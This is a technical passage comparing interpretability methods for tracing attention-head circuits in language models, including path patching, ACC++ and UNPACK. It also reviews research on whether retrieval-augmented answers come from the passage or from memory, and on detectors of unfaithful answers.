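The main drawback is the number of runs. All senders share the two runs in step 1, but each needs two more of its own. A retrieval head with 20 layers of 32 heads before it has 640 possible senders, so testing its query takes about 1,280 runs per prompt pair, or 256,000 for 200 pairs. Testing the key and value too doubles that.

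### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the indirect-object task, which uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their counterfactual prompts had three unrelated names, so no name repeated. They worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads.

The heads with the largest positive effect on the answer were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on, counting from 0). These Name Mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, so they are this task's counterpart of a retrieval head. Path patching then identified three connections behind them:

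| Senders | Receivers | Branch | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition heads | Name Mover heads | Queries, at the final position | Less attention to "John" |
| Duplicate Token and Induction heads | S-Inhibition heads | Values, at the second "John" | Supply the position of the first "John" |
| Previous Token heads | Induction heads | Keys, at the word after the first "John" | Mark that word as the one that follows "John" |

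What the S-Inhibition heads send is mostly a position. Wang and colleagues built prompts that altered the name and its position separately, and found that the logit difference was roughly

2.31 P + 0.99 T

Here P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. A retrieval head's query might similarly contain something like "the second landmark mentioned" instead of "the Space Needle".

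The induction heads here help to indicate where the repeated name first appeared, instead of supplying the next word as induction heads normally do. A head's usual label is therefore weak evidence about its role in a new circuit.

The researchers used the circuit to make a prediction they could test on new prompts. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it prefer "John" more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding an extra mention of "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. This kind of test is useful for any trace because it doesn't depend on the choice of ablation method.

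The study left two gaps that matter for retrieval. Wang and colleagues did not test the Name Movers' keys, since "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. In a retrieval prompt, the key in the passage may be half of the explanation, so it should be tested too. Wang and colleagues also did not analyze the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail.

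### Patching the Space Needle prompt

The test passage should name two cities, as in "The Space Needle is in New York. The Gateway Arch is in St. Louis." The question asks about the Space Needle. The two measurements are the retrieval head's attention to each city and the logit of "New" minus the logit of "St".

Each branch needs its own counterfactual:

- **Keys.** Exchange the two landmarks in the passage and leave the cities where they are. Patch each earlier head into the retrieval head's keys at both cities. A head that links a city to its landmark should shift attention from "New" to "St".
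- **Queries.** Keep the passage and ask about the Gateway Arch instead. Patch each earlier head into the query at the final position. A head that brings in the subject of the question should cause the same shift.
- **Values.** Exchange the cities and patch the values. The attention should stay where it was while the logits change. Without V-composition, no earlier head will show an effect.

Suppose the logit difference is 4, and patching a head into the keys lowers it to 1.5, while patching the same head into the query lowers it only to 3.9. That head works mainly through K-composition. If it attends from "New" to "Needle" in the passage, the next step is to make it the receiver and repeat the process to find what made it attend there. On the query side, the same process should lead from the final position back to "Needle" in the question.

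Later heads recompute in step 4, so self-repair can hide part of the effect on the answer. Self-repair can't change the retrieval head's own attention, so it is useful to record both that attention and the answer.

### Splitting an attention score into signals

Path patching shows that one head affects another, but not what it sends. To find out, one can use the singular value decomposition, with which Merullo and colleagues split each head's matrix in GPT-2 small into 64 simple pieces. For a head's QK matrix,

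QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

so the attention score, before division by √d, is

x_iᵀ QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

A term is large only if the query position has a large component along u_k and the key position has a large component along its partner v_k.

In each S-Inhibition head, one piece carries most of the signal. Merullo and colleagues replaced such a head's output with multiples of the direction that this piece writes. The multiple determined whether the Name Mover attended less to the first name or the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated.

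They then tested prompts that named several objects and repeated all but one, which the model had to supply. With three objects, setting three of these directions according to the position of the right answer raised GPT-2's accuracy from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. At around ten objects, the regions of this three-dimensional space that directed the model to each item began to fragment. A signal with so few dimensions may be enough to pick between two names but not among thirty candidate answers in a passage, though larger models handled longer lists and may use another mechanism.

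*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching along a single direction can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues checked for this by copying only the inhibition signal from one prompt to another. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average but reversed the answer in just 35% of cases, so the signal seems to be a main route rather than the whole mechanism.

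*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) uses the idea to trace individual prompts. The method discards the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less and treats the rest as signal, usually 20 terms or fewer and often only two or three. It then measures how much each earlier head wrote along the directions of the remaining terms. This filter makes S-Inhibition head 8.6 stand out among the dozens of heads that otherwise seem to feed a Name Mover.

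Of the heads in Franco and Crovella's most frequent connections, 52% belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and these heads made up 69% of that circuit. Some of the extra heads may also belong in the circuit, since the trace found early components that write to the position of "Mary", the key side, which the original study skipped. When Franco and Crovella subtracted a signal, the model nearly always did worse, and when they doubled it, the model did better. These interventions were tiny, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the residual stream before and after.

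### ACC++

The next version, called attention-causal communication (ACC), defined more exactly what a trace should find. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, without which the head would not have attended to the token. ACC++, from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, solves this problem in four steps. For the query side of the Space Needle prompt, they are:

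1. Choose the retrieval head and two positions, the final one and "New".
2. Write the residual stream at the final position as a sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the embedding.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's query directions u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 of them.
4. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention on "New". Remove candidates, largest first, until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the connections in the trace.

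The procedure for the key side is the same, except that it uses the directions v_k and removes each candidate at every position in the prompt, because the softmax normalizes across all the keys. Repeating the four steps for each head found this way, at each position it attends to strongly, produces a circuit.

The estimate in step 4 is

effect = ∫₀¹ p_New(t) · (c_New − Σ_j p_j(t) c_j) dt

where c_j is what the candidate adds to the score of position j, and p(t) is the attention pattern when all scores are multiplied by t. A candidate that adds the same amount everywhere gets zero, as it should.

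The older ACC compared the score of "New" with the plain average of all the other scores, which approximates softmax poorly in a long prompt. Suppose that in a 1,000-token prompt, "New" and "St" both score 10 and every other token scores 0, so each gets 0.49 of the attention. A signal that lowers the score of "St" from 10 to 6 raises the attention on "New" to 0.94. But it lowers the average of the other scores by only 0.004, so the older ACC would probably not detect it.

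The change made the circuits much smaller. These are the results for the indirect-object task:

| Model | Connections with ACC | Connections with ACC++ | Signals judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The shares in the last column come from a lenient test. One language model wrote a short description of each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a language model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. A signal passed if the difference was statistically significant, even if it was small. In Gemma, the judge's median accuracy was 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. Gemma is the largest of the three models and has the lowest share, so the signals may be harder to interpret in much larger models.

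### Rotary positions

Merullo and colleagues could not analyze queries and keys in models that rotate them by position, because the effective QK matrix then changes with the distance between the two tokens. Most current open models do this. ACC handled it with a separate matrix for each distance. ACC++ moves the rotation into the input instead. If R_i is the rotation at position i, it replaces x_i on the query side with

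x̃_i = W_Q⁺ R_i W_Q x_i

where W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q, so that W_Q W_Q⁺ is the identity. Multiplying x̃_i by W_Q then gives exactly the rotated query. The same trick works for keys, and a single decomposition per head is enough. It does mean that the same vector can produce a different signal at a different position, which makes the signals harder to interpret.

### What ACC++ would miss on a retrieval prompt

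ACC++ explains only where a head attends, so it doesn't trace V-composition. If an earlier head has copied "New" to the full stop at the end of the sentence and the retrieval head reads it there, ACC++ can explain the attention to the full stop but not how "New" got there.

The trace also stops at MLPs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". An MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and this head then moves "Austin" to the final position. We would expect this kind of Q-composition in retrieval too, although the answer here comes from memory. But the trace can't show which heads supplied the information the MLP used. On the Space Needle prompt, the query branch could likewise end at an MLP before reaching the question.

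The default threshold, k/d, is a more immediate problem. Here d is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With k = 2.5, the threshold is 0.125 in a 20-token prompt and 0.0008 in a 3,000-token one. A head that puts a thousandth of its attention on some word in the longer prompt would count as attending strongly, and the trace would have to include the causes of that attention. Franco, Rohr and colleagues say they don't know how the rule behaves in other settings. For a long passage, it seems better to set a fixed threshold, such as 0.1, and check whether the circuit changes much at 0.05 or 0.2.

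### Different wordings produce different circuits

ACC++ produces a separate circuit for each prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 sentence templates. Franco, Rohr and colleagues compared these circuits across prompts. In GPT-2 small, they fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the name to be predicted came first or second in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups that followed the surface wording.

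Many of the same heads appeared in both of GPT-2's groups, but they received different signals. The signals entering the query of Name Mover 9.9 in one group pointed roughly opposite to those in the other. When the answer was the second name, four heads marked that name with a signal automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote the matching signal at the final position. When the answer was the first name, the labels were vaguer and described repeated or parallel structure. The labels are only suggestive, but the split between the groups doesn't depend on them, and it fits the earlier finding that the S-Inhibition heads mostly send a position.

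A multilingual model also used the same heads for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, though some of the signals were specific to one language.

Retrieved passages vary far more than these templates do. An average over many passages could therefore describe a circuit that the model doesn't use on any single prompt, and a trace of one prompt may not apply to a paraphrase. It makes sense to trace several wordings of the Space Needle passage, with the relevant sentence in both first and second position, before averaging.

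### UNPACK

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) present UNPACK, a method that runs the model once, keeps all attention weights and MLP activations fixed, and passes credit backwards from the answer or any chosen head.

When credit reaches a head at position i, UNPACK first divides it among the positions that the head read, in proportion to

A_ij (OV x_j · d)

where d is the vector that the whole attention layer wrote at position i. This takes care of attention sinks. When Chen and colleagues divided the credit by attention weight alone, the first token received more than any other on 32% of indirect-object prompts. With the formula above, that never happened.

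The credit for each position then splits into three equal parts, for the key, the query and the value. Each part goes to the earlier components in proportion to what they contributed. If o_j is what a component wrote at position j, the shares are proportional to:

- **Keys:** x_iᵀ QK o_j
- **Queries:** o_iᵀ QK x_j
- **Values:** (W_V o_j) · (W_V x_j)

The process repeats until all the credit has reached the embeddings. It also traces credit through MLPs, neuron by neuron, which ACC++ does not do.

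When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum inflates the shares. Contributions of 5 and −4, for example, would get 500% and −400% of the credit. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In this example that minimum is 7.2, so the shares become 69% and −56%. Without the minimum, UNPACK's ranking of input tokens was no better than chance.

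UNPACK can rank the sources within a branch. But it fixes the split into thirds in advance, so the amount of credit can't show that the query matters more than the value, whereas path patching can.

To test the ranking, Chen and colleagues started from the heads in the indirect-object circuit and checked where UNPACK placed the known senders, over 100 prompts. The ranks are medians for the best-placed head in each group:

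| Receivers and branch | Known senders | Rank without layer 0 | How often found | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers, queries | S-Inhibition | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| S-Inhibition, values | Duplicate Token | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| S-Inhibition, values | Induction | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Induction, keys | Previous Token | 3 | 98% | 7 |
| Name Movers, keys (for comparison) | S-Inhibition | 10 | 48% | 21 |

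UNPACK recovers all three connections and puts the S-Inhibition heads in the right branch. This is impressive for a method that uses no counterfactual prompts, though someone without a known circuit would still have to decide how far down each list to go.

On larger models the test was different. Chen and colleagues added up how strongly each component affects all later attention heads, or all later MLPs, then removed that contribution and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. These are the average rank correlations between score and damage among components in the same layer:

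| Model | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The scores remain reliable in larger models, but each one measures a component's total influence on everything after it. The correlations therefore don't validate any single connection in a trace of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

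On the Space Needle prompt, one would start at the retrieval head and list the top sources in the key branch at "New" and in the query branch at the final position. If the top query source is a head that attends to "Needle" in the question, its value branch should show what information it read from that token.

### Contribution is not causal effect

The last column of the rank table is worse because heads in layer 0 push the others down the ranking. Chen and colleagues found that these layer 0 heads receive a lot of credit on every prompt, including control prompts where no name repeats and the task doesn't exist. They compare the heads to a bias term, a constant the model always adds.

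The formula for the key branch may be part of the reason. It is computed one position at a time, so it assigns a contribution even to a head that raises every attention score equally, although this doesn't change the softmax output.

Chen and colleagues suggest comparing each earlier head's share of the credit on task prompts with its share on control prompts. For the S-Inhibition heads, the share from Duplicate Token head 3.0 dropped from 4.4% on the task prompts to 0.2% on the control prompts, and the share from Induction head 5.5 dropped from 3.0% to 0.25%. The shares from most layer-0 heads hardly changed. For the Space Needle prompt, the control would be the subject-swapped passage, which puts the Gateway Arch in New York.

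This comparison helps, but it can produce both false negatives and false positives. Head 0.1 is one of the two Duplicate Token heads that Wang and colleagues found by path patching, so it has a causal effect on this task. The comparison would rule it out because its share of the credit rose from 10.8% to 14.7% on the control prompts. For the Induction heads' queries, the comparison gives a false positive. UNPACK gives the Duplicate Token heads a median rank of 1 among the sources of those queries, and the credit that head 3.0 gets from the Induction heads falls by 92% on the control prompts, which implies that head 3.0 matters. But when Wang and colleagues patched the Induction heads' queries, they found no head with a significant effect on the answer.

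A contribution to a query is especially easy to overrate, because it has no effect without a matching key. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks weight matrices into small parts, describes a query part that responds strongly to verbs such as "are" and "were". Removing it made no difference on some of those words, because it matters only when an earlier token has a matching key. Similarly, a head could write "the question is about the Space Needle" into the retrieval head's query on every run, but have no effect when the retrieved passage is about something else.

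ACC++ is closer to a causal test because it calculates how a head's attention would change if a signal were absent. But it does this from a single run, with everything else held fixed, and it measures the effect on the head's attention, not on the model's answer. A signal can be essential to a head's attention even when later layers cancel that head's output.

### Choosing a method

| | Path patching | ACC++ | UNPACK |
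|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompt | One for each branch | None | None for the trace, one to screen out constant contributions |
| Use of the weights | Only to run the model | Decomposes each head's QK matrix | Splits scores and values by component |
| Runs per prompt | Two per sender, plus two | One | One, plus a backward pass |
| Branches | Query, key and value | Query and key | Query, key and value, with equal credit |
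| MLPs | Part of the route between heads | Named as sources but not traced further | Traced |
| What a positive result means | Changing this connection changes the answer | Without these signals the head would not attend there | This component contributed in this run |

ACC++ and UNPACK are best used to shortlist heads for path patching. With 20 candidate heads instead of 640, testing the query on 200 prompt pairs takes 8,400 runs instead of about 256,000. Where the two methods disagree, patching both sets of candidates is safer. The shortlist should also include a few heads that neither method picked, to check how often the methods miss something.

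Nearly all the evidence that these methods find the right connections comes from short template sentences. The indirect-object prompts that Franco and Crovella used had 14 to 20 tokens. The other standard tasks involve picking a pronoun or completing a range of years. UNPACK's ablation tests used ordinary text, but none of these studies traced how a model answers a question from a retrieved document, where thousands of keys compete and several passages may mention the same city. An easy first check is to find a connection on the two-sentence passage, insert that passage into 3,000 tokens of other text, and patch the same connection again.

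## Deciding whether the answer came from the passage or from memory

Tracing a retrieval head explains only one side of the choice between "New York" and "Seattle", because other components push towards the memorized answer. Deciding where an answer came from therefore requires finding both kinds of component and testing which ones affected the answer.

### Context heads and memory heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) divided attention heads into those that promote the answer in the prompt and those that promote the memorized one. They wrote 62,992 prompts that gave a country the wrong capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. They calculated each Pythia-1.4B head's direct effect on the logit difference between the false capital and the true one, then multiplied the value vectors of promising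 heads by a constant and checked whether the answer changed.

One head in layer 15 favored the memorized capital. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 made the model give the prompt's city 88% of the time and the memorized one 4% of the time. Pushing the model towards memory was harder, and the effect did not carry over to CounterFact, a dataset with many kinds of facts. A negative multiplier reverses what the head normally writes instead of just removing it, so the result shows that this head can control the answer but leaves open whether it normally does.

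In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found both memory heads and context heads in the later layers of GPT-2 XL. They blocked attention from the final position to one part of the prompt at a time, and found that information about the question reaches that position before the answer does. They then used path patching to find the heads that favor one source, and removed them. On average over eight models, removing context heads raised the share of memory-based answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

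Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL a true statement and a false one in the same prompt. The model chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, and the blocking experiments suggested that it copied this answer from the true statement instead of recalling it. This is some evidence that a model may use a passage even when it has already memorized the answer. However, the two statements contradicted each other, so the result doesn't show what happens when the only passage agrees with memory.

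### One circuit for the passage and another for memory

Basu and colleagues looked for both circuits in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. They used 1,000 questions with the two kinds of edited passage described earlier, one containing a plausible false answer to find the passage circuit and one containing a dash or something similar to find the memory circuit.

They scored each component by activation patching at the final position, holding all other components fixed. The score was one minus the probability that the model still gave its original answer, so a score near 1 means the patch made that answer very unlikely. They then patched the highest-scoring components together, adding more until the score was high enough.

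When the model answered from the passage, about 10 heads were enough to score above 0.95. When it answered from memory, it took more than 30 heads to reach a fairly high score, and the MLPs mattered more. Ablating the direct connections from the passage circuit's heads to the output also greatly reduced accuracy on other datasets (NQ-Swap, Natural Questions and HotPotQA), whereas ablating a random circuit reduced it much less.

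Basu and colleagues list more heads in both circuits than chance would predict, although they describe the overlap as low. For Llama-3-8B, they list 14 context heads and 83 memory heads out of 1,024. Two random lists of these lengths would share about one head (14 × 83 / 1,024 = 1.1), but these share six. The strongest memory head, 31.7 (layer 31, head 7), is also the third-strongest context head. A head's presence in one list is therefore weak evidence about where an answer came from.

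The memory circuit also covers less than its name suggests. If a passage gives the Space Needle's location as a dash, it contains no alternative to "Seattle", so the circuit shows only how a model answers when the passage has nothing usable. The model may reject a plausible answer, such as "New York", in a different way.

The researchers could also switch the models from memory to the passage. When they multiplied the context heads' highest attention score on the passage by ten before the softmax, the models took their answer from the passage on 92% of the memory questions. Removing the top MLPs of the memory circuit had the same effect on 68% of them. The "answer" in those passages was a dash or something similar, so the heads can force copying even when the copied token makes no sense.

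### Attribution from a single head

In each model, a few context heads attend sharply to the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues use one of them in ATTNATTRIB, a method for finding the source of an answer:

1. Choose the head whose attention over the passage is the most concentrated.
2. For each token of the answer, find the sentence where this head puts its highest attention weight.
3. Rank these sentences by that weight and return the top few.

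The method needs only the run that produces the answer. It found the right sentence more often than asking the model for its source, searching for the most similar sentence, or using gradients did. It was less accurate when the answer combined several facts. In Llama-3-8B, its F1 score, which balances missed sentences against wrong ones, fell from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.43 on five-step questions.

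ATTNATTRIB returns a sentence from the passage but can't show whether the model used it, because the chosen head still attends to the answer's place in the passage when the model answers from memory. Basu and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 9% by adding the sentence the head had found to the prompt. This helps only because the head can find the right sentence even when the model doesn't use it.

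The study also traced very little composition. Its circuits consist mainly of heads and MLPs that act directly on the logits. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers went one step further back and found components that affect those heads, with a score of 0.71, but they found no use for these components. They patched only at the final position, which can reveal what feeds a retrieval head's query. The information that marks "New" as the Space Needle's city would be in the key at an earlier position, so this search would miss it.

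### A probe that labels the source

Kahardipraja and colleagues compared each head's contribution with and without a passage, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used relevance propagation, which starts from an answer's logit and passes credit backwards through the model, much as UNPACK does. For each head, they kept only the positive credit and calculated

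difference score = average credit for the passage's answer, given a swapped passage − average credit for the true answer, given no passage

The 100 highest-scoring heads are the context heads, and the 100 lowest-scoring are the memory heads. In Llama, ablating 20 heads of the relevant kind reduced recall (how much of the expected answer appears in the output) by 14–64%, depending on the test. Heads found on NQ-Swap also mattered on TriviaQA. Ablating 20 context heads did about as much damage as ablating 100 heads chosen with Wu and colleagues' attention-based retrieval score.

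Because the score is a difference, heads that contribute strongly to answers from both sources can be missing from both lists. A head with a credit of 5 in both conditions has a difference score of 0, while a head with credits of 2 and 0 scores 2. Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that some heads in the middle of the ranking have no exclusive role.

Ablating the context heads also hurt answers when there was no passage. The researchers suspected that some of these heads read the question, so they measured the credit assigned to each head's attention to the question and to the answer in the passage. This gave them two groups, task heads and retrieval heads.

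To test the task heads, researchers saved the heads' outputs from a run with a question about one person, then added them to a run with another person's biography but no question. Llama answered the missing question with 95% recall, compared with 18% for random heads. To test the retrieval heads, they hid a poem's title in a biography and raised the heads' attention to it. Llama copied the title with 93% recall, compared with 16% for random heads.

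If ablating a group of context heads changes "New York" to another answer, the model may have lost information about the passage's answer or about the question. Ablating the retrieval heads separately and checking that the model can still answer without a passage helps distinguish the two. The task heads are mostly in the middle layers and the retrieval heads in later ones. This order is consistent with Q-composition, in which the task heads' output would shape the retrieval heads' queries, but the study didn't test that connection.

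A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, also uses the retrieval heads. For each head, it measures how strongly the head's output at the final position raises the logit of the token the model is about to produce. It then uses a weighted sum of these measurements to label the token as coming from the passage or from memory. To find the token's source, the probe weights the heads' attention maps in the same way, adds them up and picks the position with the highest total.

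| Model | AUC for passage or memory | Correct position, from attention | Correct position, from relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 84% | 96% |

AUC is the chance that a random passage token gets a higher score than a random memory token, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.95 means about one such pair in 20 is in the wrong order.

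The probe identifies the source of an answer better than ATTNATTRIB because it includes what the heads write. But it was trained on NQ-Swap passages that contradict the model's memory, where the answer itself shows which source the model used. When a true passage and the model's memory both give "Seattle", the answer can't provide a label for training or checking the probe. If the probe classifies the source as the passage in that case, this shows that the retrieval heads wrote "Seattle", but not that the answer would have changed without them.

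### The same heads after instruction tuning

Researchers often study base models, while most people use instruction-tuned ones. Pandere and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They gave each model false facts in a terse form, such as a single sentence saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and in a coherent form, which was a short passage with supporting details. The table shows the share of prompts on which the models followed the false fact.

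| Family | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Tuning made all three models much more likely to reject a terse falsehood but barely changed how they responded to a coherent one. Pandere and colleagues attribute this to the supporting evidence. They may be right, but the coherent prompts are also longer, state the false answer three to five times, and end with a question. The terse prompts end by repeating the first sentence up to the answer, so an ordinary induction head could complete them. The researchers also left out the chat template, the formatting that tuned models normally receive.

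Length alone can have a large effect. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between a false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In newer model families, the same filler often lowered that share.

The effect of tuning also varies between model families. Fouilhé and colleagues found that tuning lowered the share of answers from memory by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version. Researchers therefore have to measure how much each tuned model relies on its context.

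Tuning seems to change how strongly heads act more than which heads matter. With terse prompts, the base and tuned versions shared eight or nine of their ten most important heads. Their connections, tested only on these prompts, overlapped less. The two versions shared 38 of their 50 strongest connections in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tools developed on base models should work on their tuned versions. This seems reasonable for a list of heads but less safe for a trace of composition, which should be repeated on the tuned model.

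They checked the roles of the heads by strengthening or ablating the top five context heads or the top five memory heads. They ran six such interventions on each of six models, and all 36 changed the answers in the predicted direction. The paper gives the probability of this happening by chance as 2⁻³⁶, which assumes that the 36 tests are independent. They are not, because several interventions act on the same five heads, but the result is still hard to explain by chance.

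The size of the effects is more informative. The next table combines the rates above with the drops from ablating five context heads:

| Model | Follows the terse falsehood | After ablation | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.675 | 0.37 | 46% |
| Llama, tuned | 0.263 | 0.16 | 38% |
| Qwen, base | 0.645 | 0.24 | 64% |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.220 | 0.10 | 55% |
| Gemma, base | 0.870 | 0.04 | 95% |
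| Gemma, tuned | 0.369 | 0.03 | 92% |

Within each model family, the ablation removes a similar share of the effect before and after tuning, which supports the claim that the same heads are responsible both times. But five heads account for nearly all of the effect in Gemma and less than half in Llama. If ablating them in Llama doesn't change an answer, that is poor evidence that the answer came from memory.

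Ablating five memory heads had a smaller effect, between 0.04 and 0.25. In both versions of Llama, at least one random set of late-layer heads had as large an effect. This fits Basu and colleagues' finding that answers from memory depend on more heads and on MLPs.

### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, question whether heads have fixed roles at all. They removed heads from a small Gemma model, one at a time, and measured how the probability of the passage's answer changed with terse and coherent falsehoods about capital cities. These are the four heads whose removal helped the passage's answer most on the terse prompts:

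| Head removed | Change with a terse falsehood | Change with a coherent falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

By the usual definition, these are memory heads on the terse prompts, because removing them makes the passage's answer more likely (the paper's text calls them context heads). On the coherent prompts, heads 9.3 and 13.5 instead support the passage's answer. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads contribute to both sources, and that which source they support more depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. This is expected under composition, since a head's output depends on its inputs as well as its weights.

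Li and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Pandere and colleagues' finding that only two or three heads per family changed roles. Pandere and colleagues compared base and tuned models on the same kind of prompt, while Li and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt in one model. A head can keep its role after tuning and still change roles when the kind of prompt changes.

The effects of removing individual heads also don't add up reliably. Li and colleagues removed heads one at a time and ranked those whose removal made the memorized answer more likely. On coherent prompts, removing the top head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

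Some heads do behave consistently. The paper's method, JuICE, keeps only heads that push in the desired direction on every type of prompt tested. It saves their outputs in a normal run, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run. Across 11 datasets and six models, JuICE steered models better than earlier methods in most cases, including on coherent falsehoods.

The distinction between context heads and memory heads works for describing a group of heads on one kind of prompt, but it is not very reliable as a permanent label for a single head. Anyone judging a retrieval system's answers should find the heads using prompts with that system's template and passage length, then test them as a group on other prompts of the same kind.

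The facts should also be realistic. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on contradictory facts and looked for the heads that determine which fact the model gives. They found no universal set, and heads that specialize in one of the competing facts were far more common for invented people than for real subjects. The contradictions were within the models' memory, so the study is only indirect evidence about retrieval, but it gives reason to distrust lists of heads based entirely on invented facts.

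### Detectors of unfaithful answers

Several detectors turn signals like these into a score for each answer. They are trained on answers that human annotators have marked as contradicting the passage or adding unsupported claims. These labels record whether the passage supports the answer, not whether the model used it. If a model recalls "Seattle" from memory without using a true passage that gives the same answer, annotators still mark the answer as faithful.

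Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, combined two measurements. The external context score is meant to capture the use of the passage. For each head and each answer token, it takes the 10% of passage tokens that get the most attention and averages their vectors from the last layer. The score is the cosine similarity between that average and the last-layer vector at the current position. The parametric knowledge score is meant to capture the use of memory. It applies the unembedding to the stream before and after an MLP and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. ReDeEP then calculates

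unfaithfulness = α × (sum of parametric scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

over a selected set of heads and late MLPs, with α and β chosen to fit the data.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had a higher average context score on faithful answers than on unfaithful ones. Sun and colleagues also concluded that the model more often loses information its heads have found than fails to attend to it. Basu and colleagues similarly found that a head can keep attending to an answer the model doesn't give.

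Both scores are indirect, however. The context score measures how similar the attended words are to the output, but doesn't measure what the head wrote. The parametric score counts any change an MLP makes, including changes based on the passage. If a passage mentions the Eiffel Tower and an MLP uses this to produce "France", the parametric score rises even though the answer depends on the passage.

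ReDeEP's best AUC for Llama-2-7B was 0.75 on RAGTruth, a dataset of annotated answers, and 0.79 on Dolly, another such dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) showed that the RAGTruth score mostly reflects the dataset's mix of tasks, which are question answering, summarizing and writing texts from structured data. Llama-2-7B made an unsupported claim in 86% of the texts it wrote from data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every text written from data, without checking its content, gets an AUC of 0.71.

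Within each task, ReDeEP did much worse. Its AUC was 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40, below chance, for data-to-text writing. With settings tuned on RAGTruth, it scored near chance on other datasets, with 0.50 on Dolly in Llama-3-8B and 0.52 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, in Llama-2-7B. Simple linear classifiers trained on the residual stream often did as well as ReDeEP on RAGTruth, but they also fell to near chance on SQuAD.

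Later detectors have higher reported scores. *InterpDetect* (2025) builds directly on ReDeEP's two measurements. RAGLens, the detector in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025), instead uses features, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to recognizable properties of the text. It records each feature's highest activation in the answer, keeps the features most informative about the labels, and adds up their separate effects.

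| Model and dataset | ReDeEP, AUC | RAGLens, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.79 | 0.88 |
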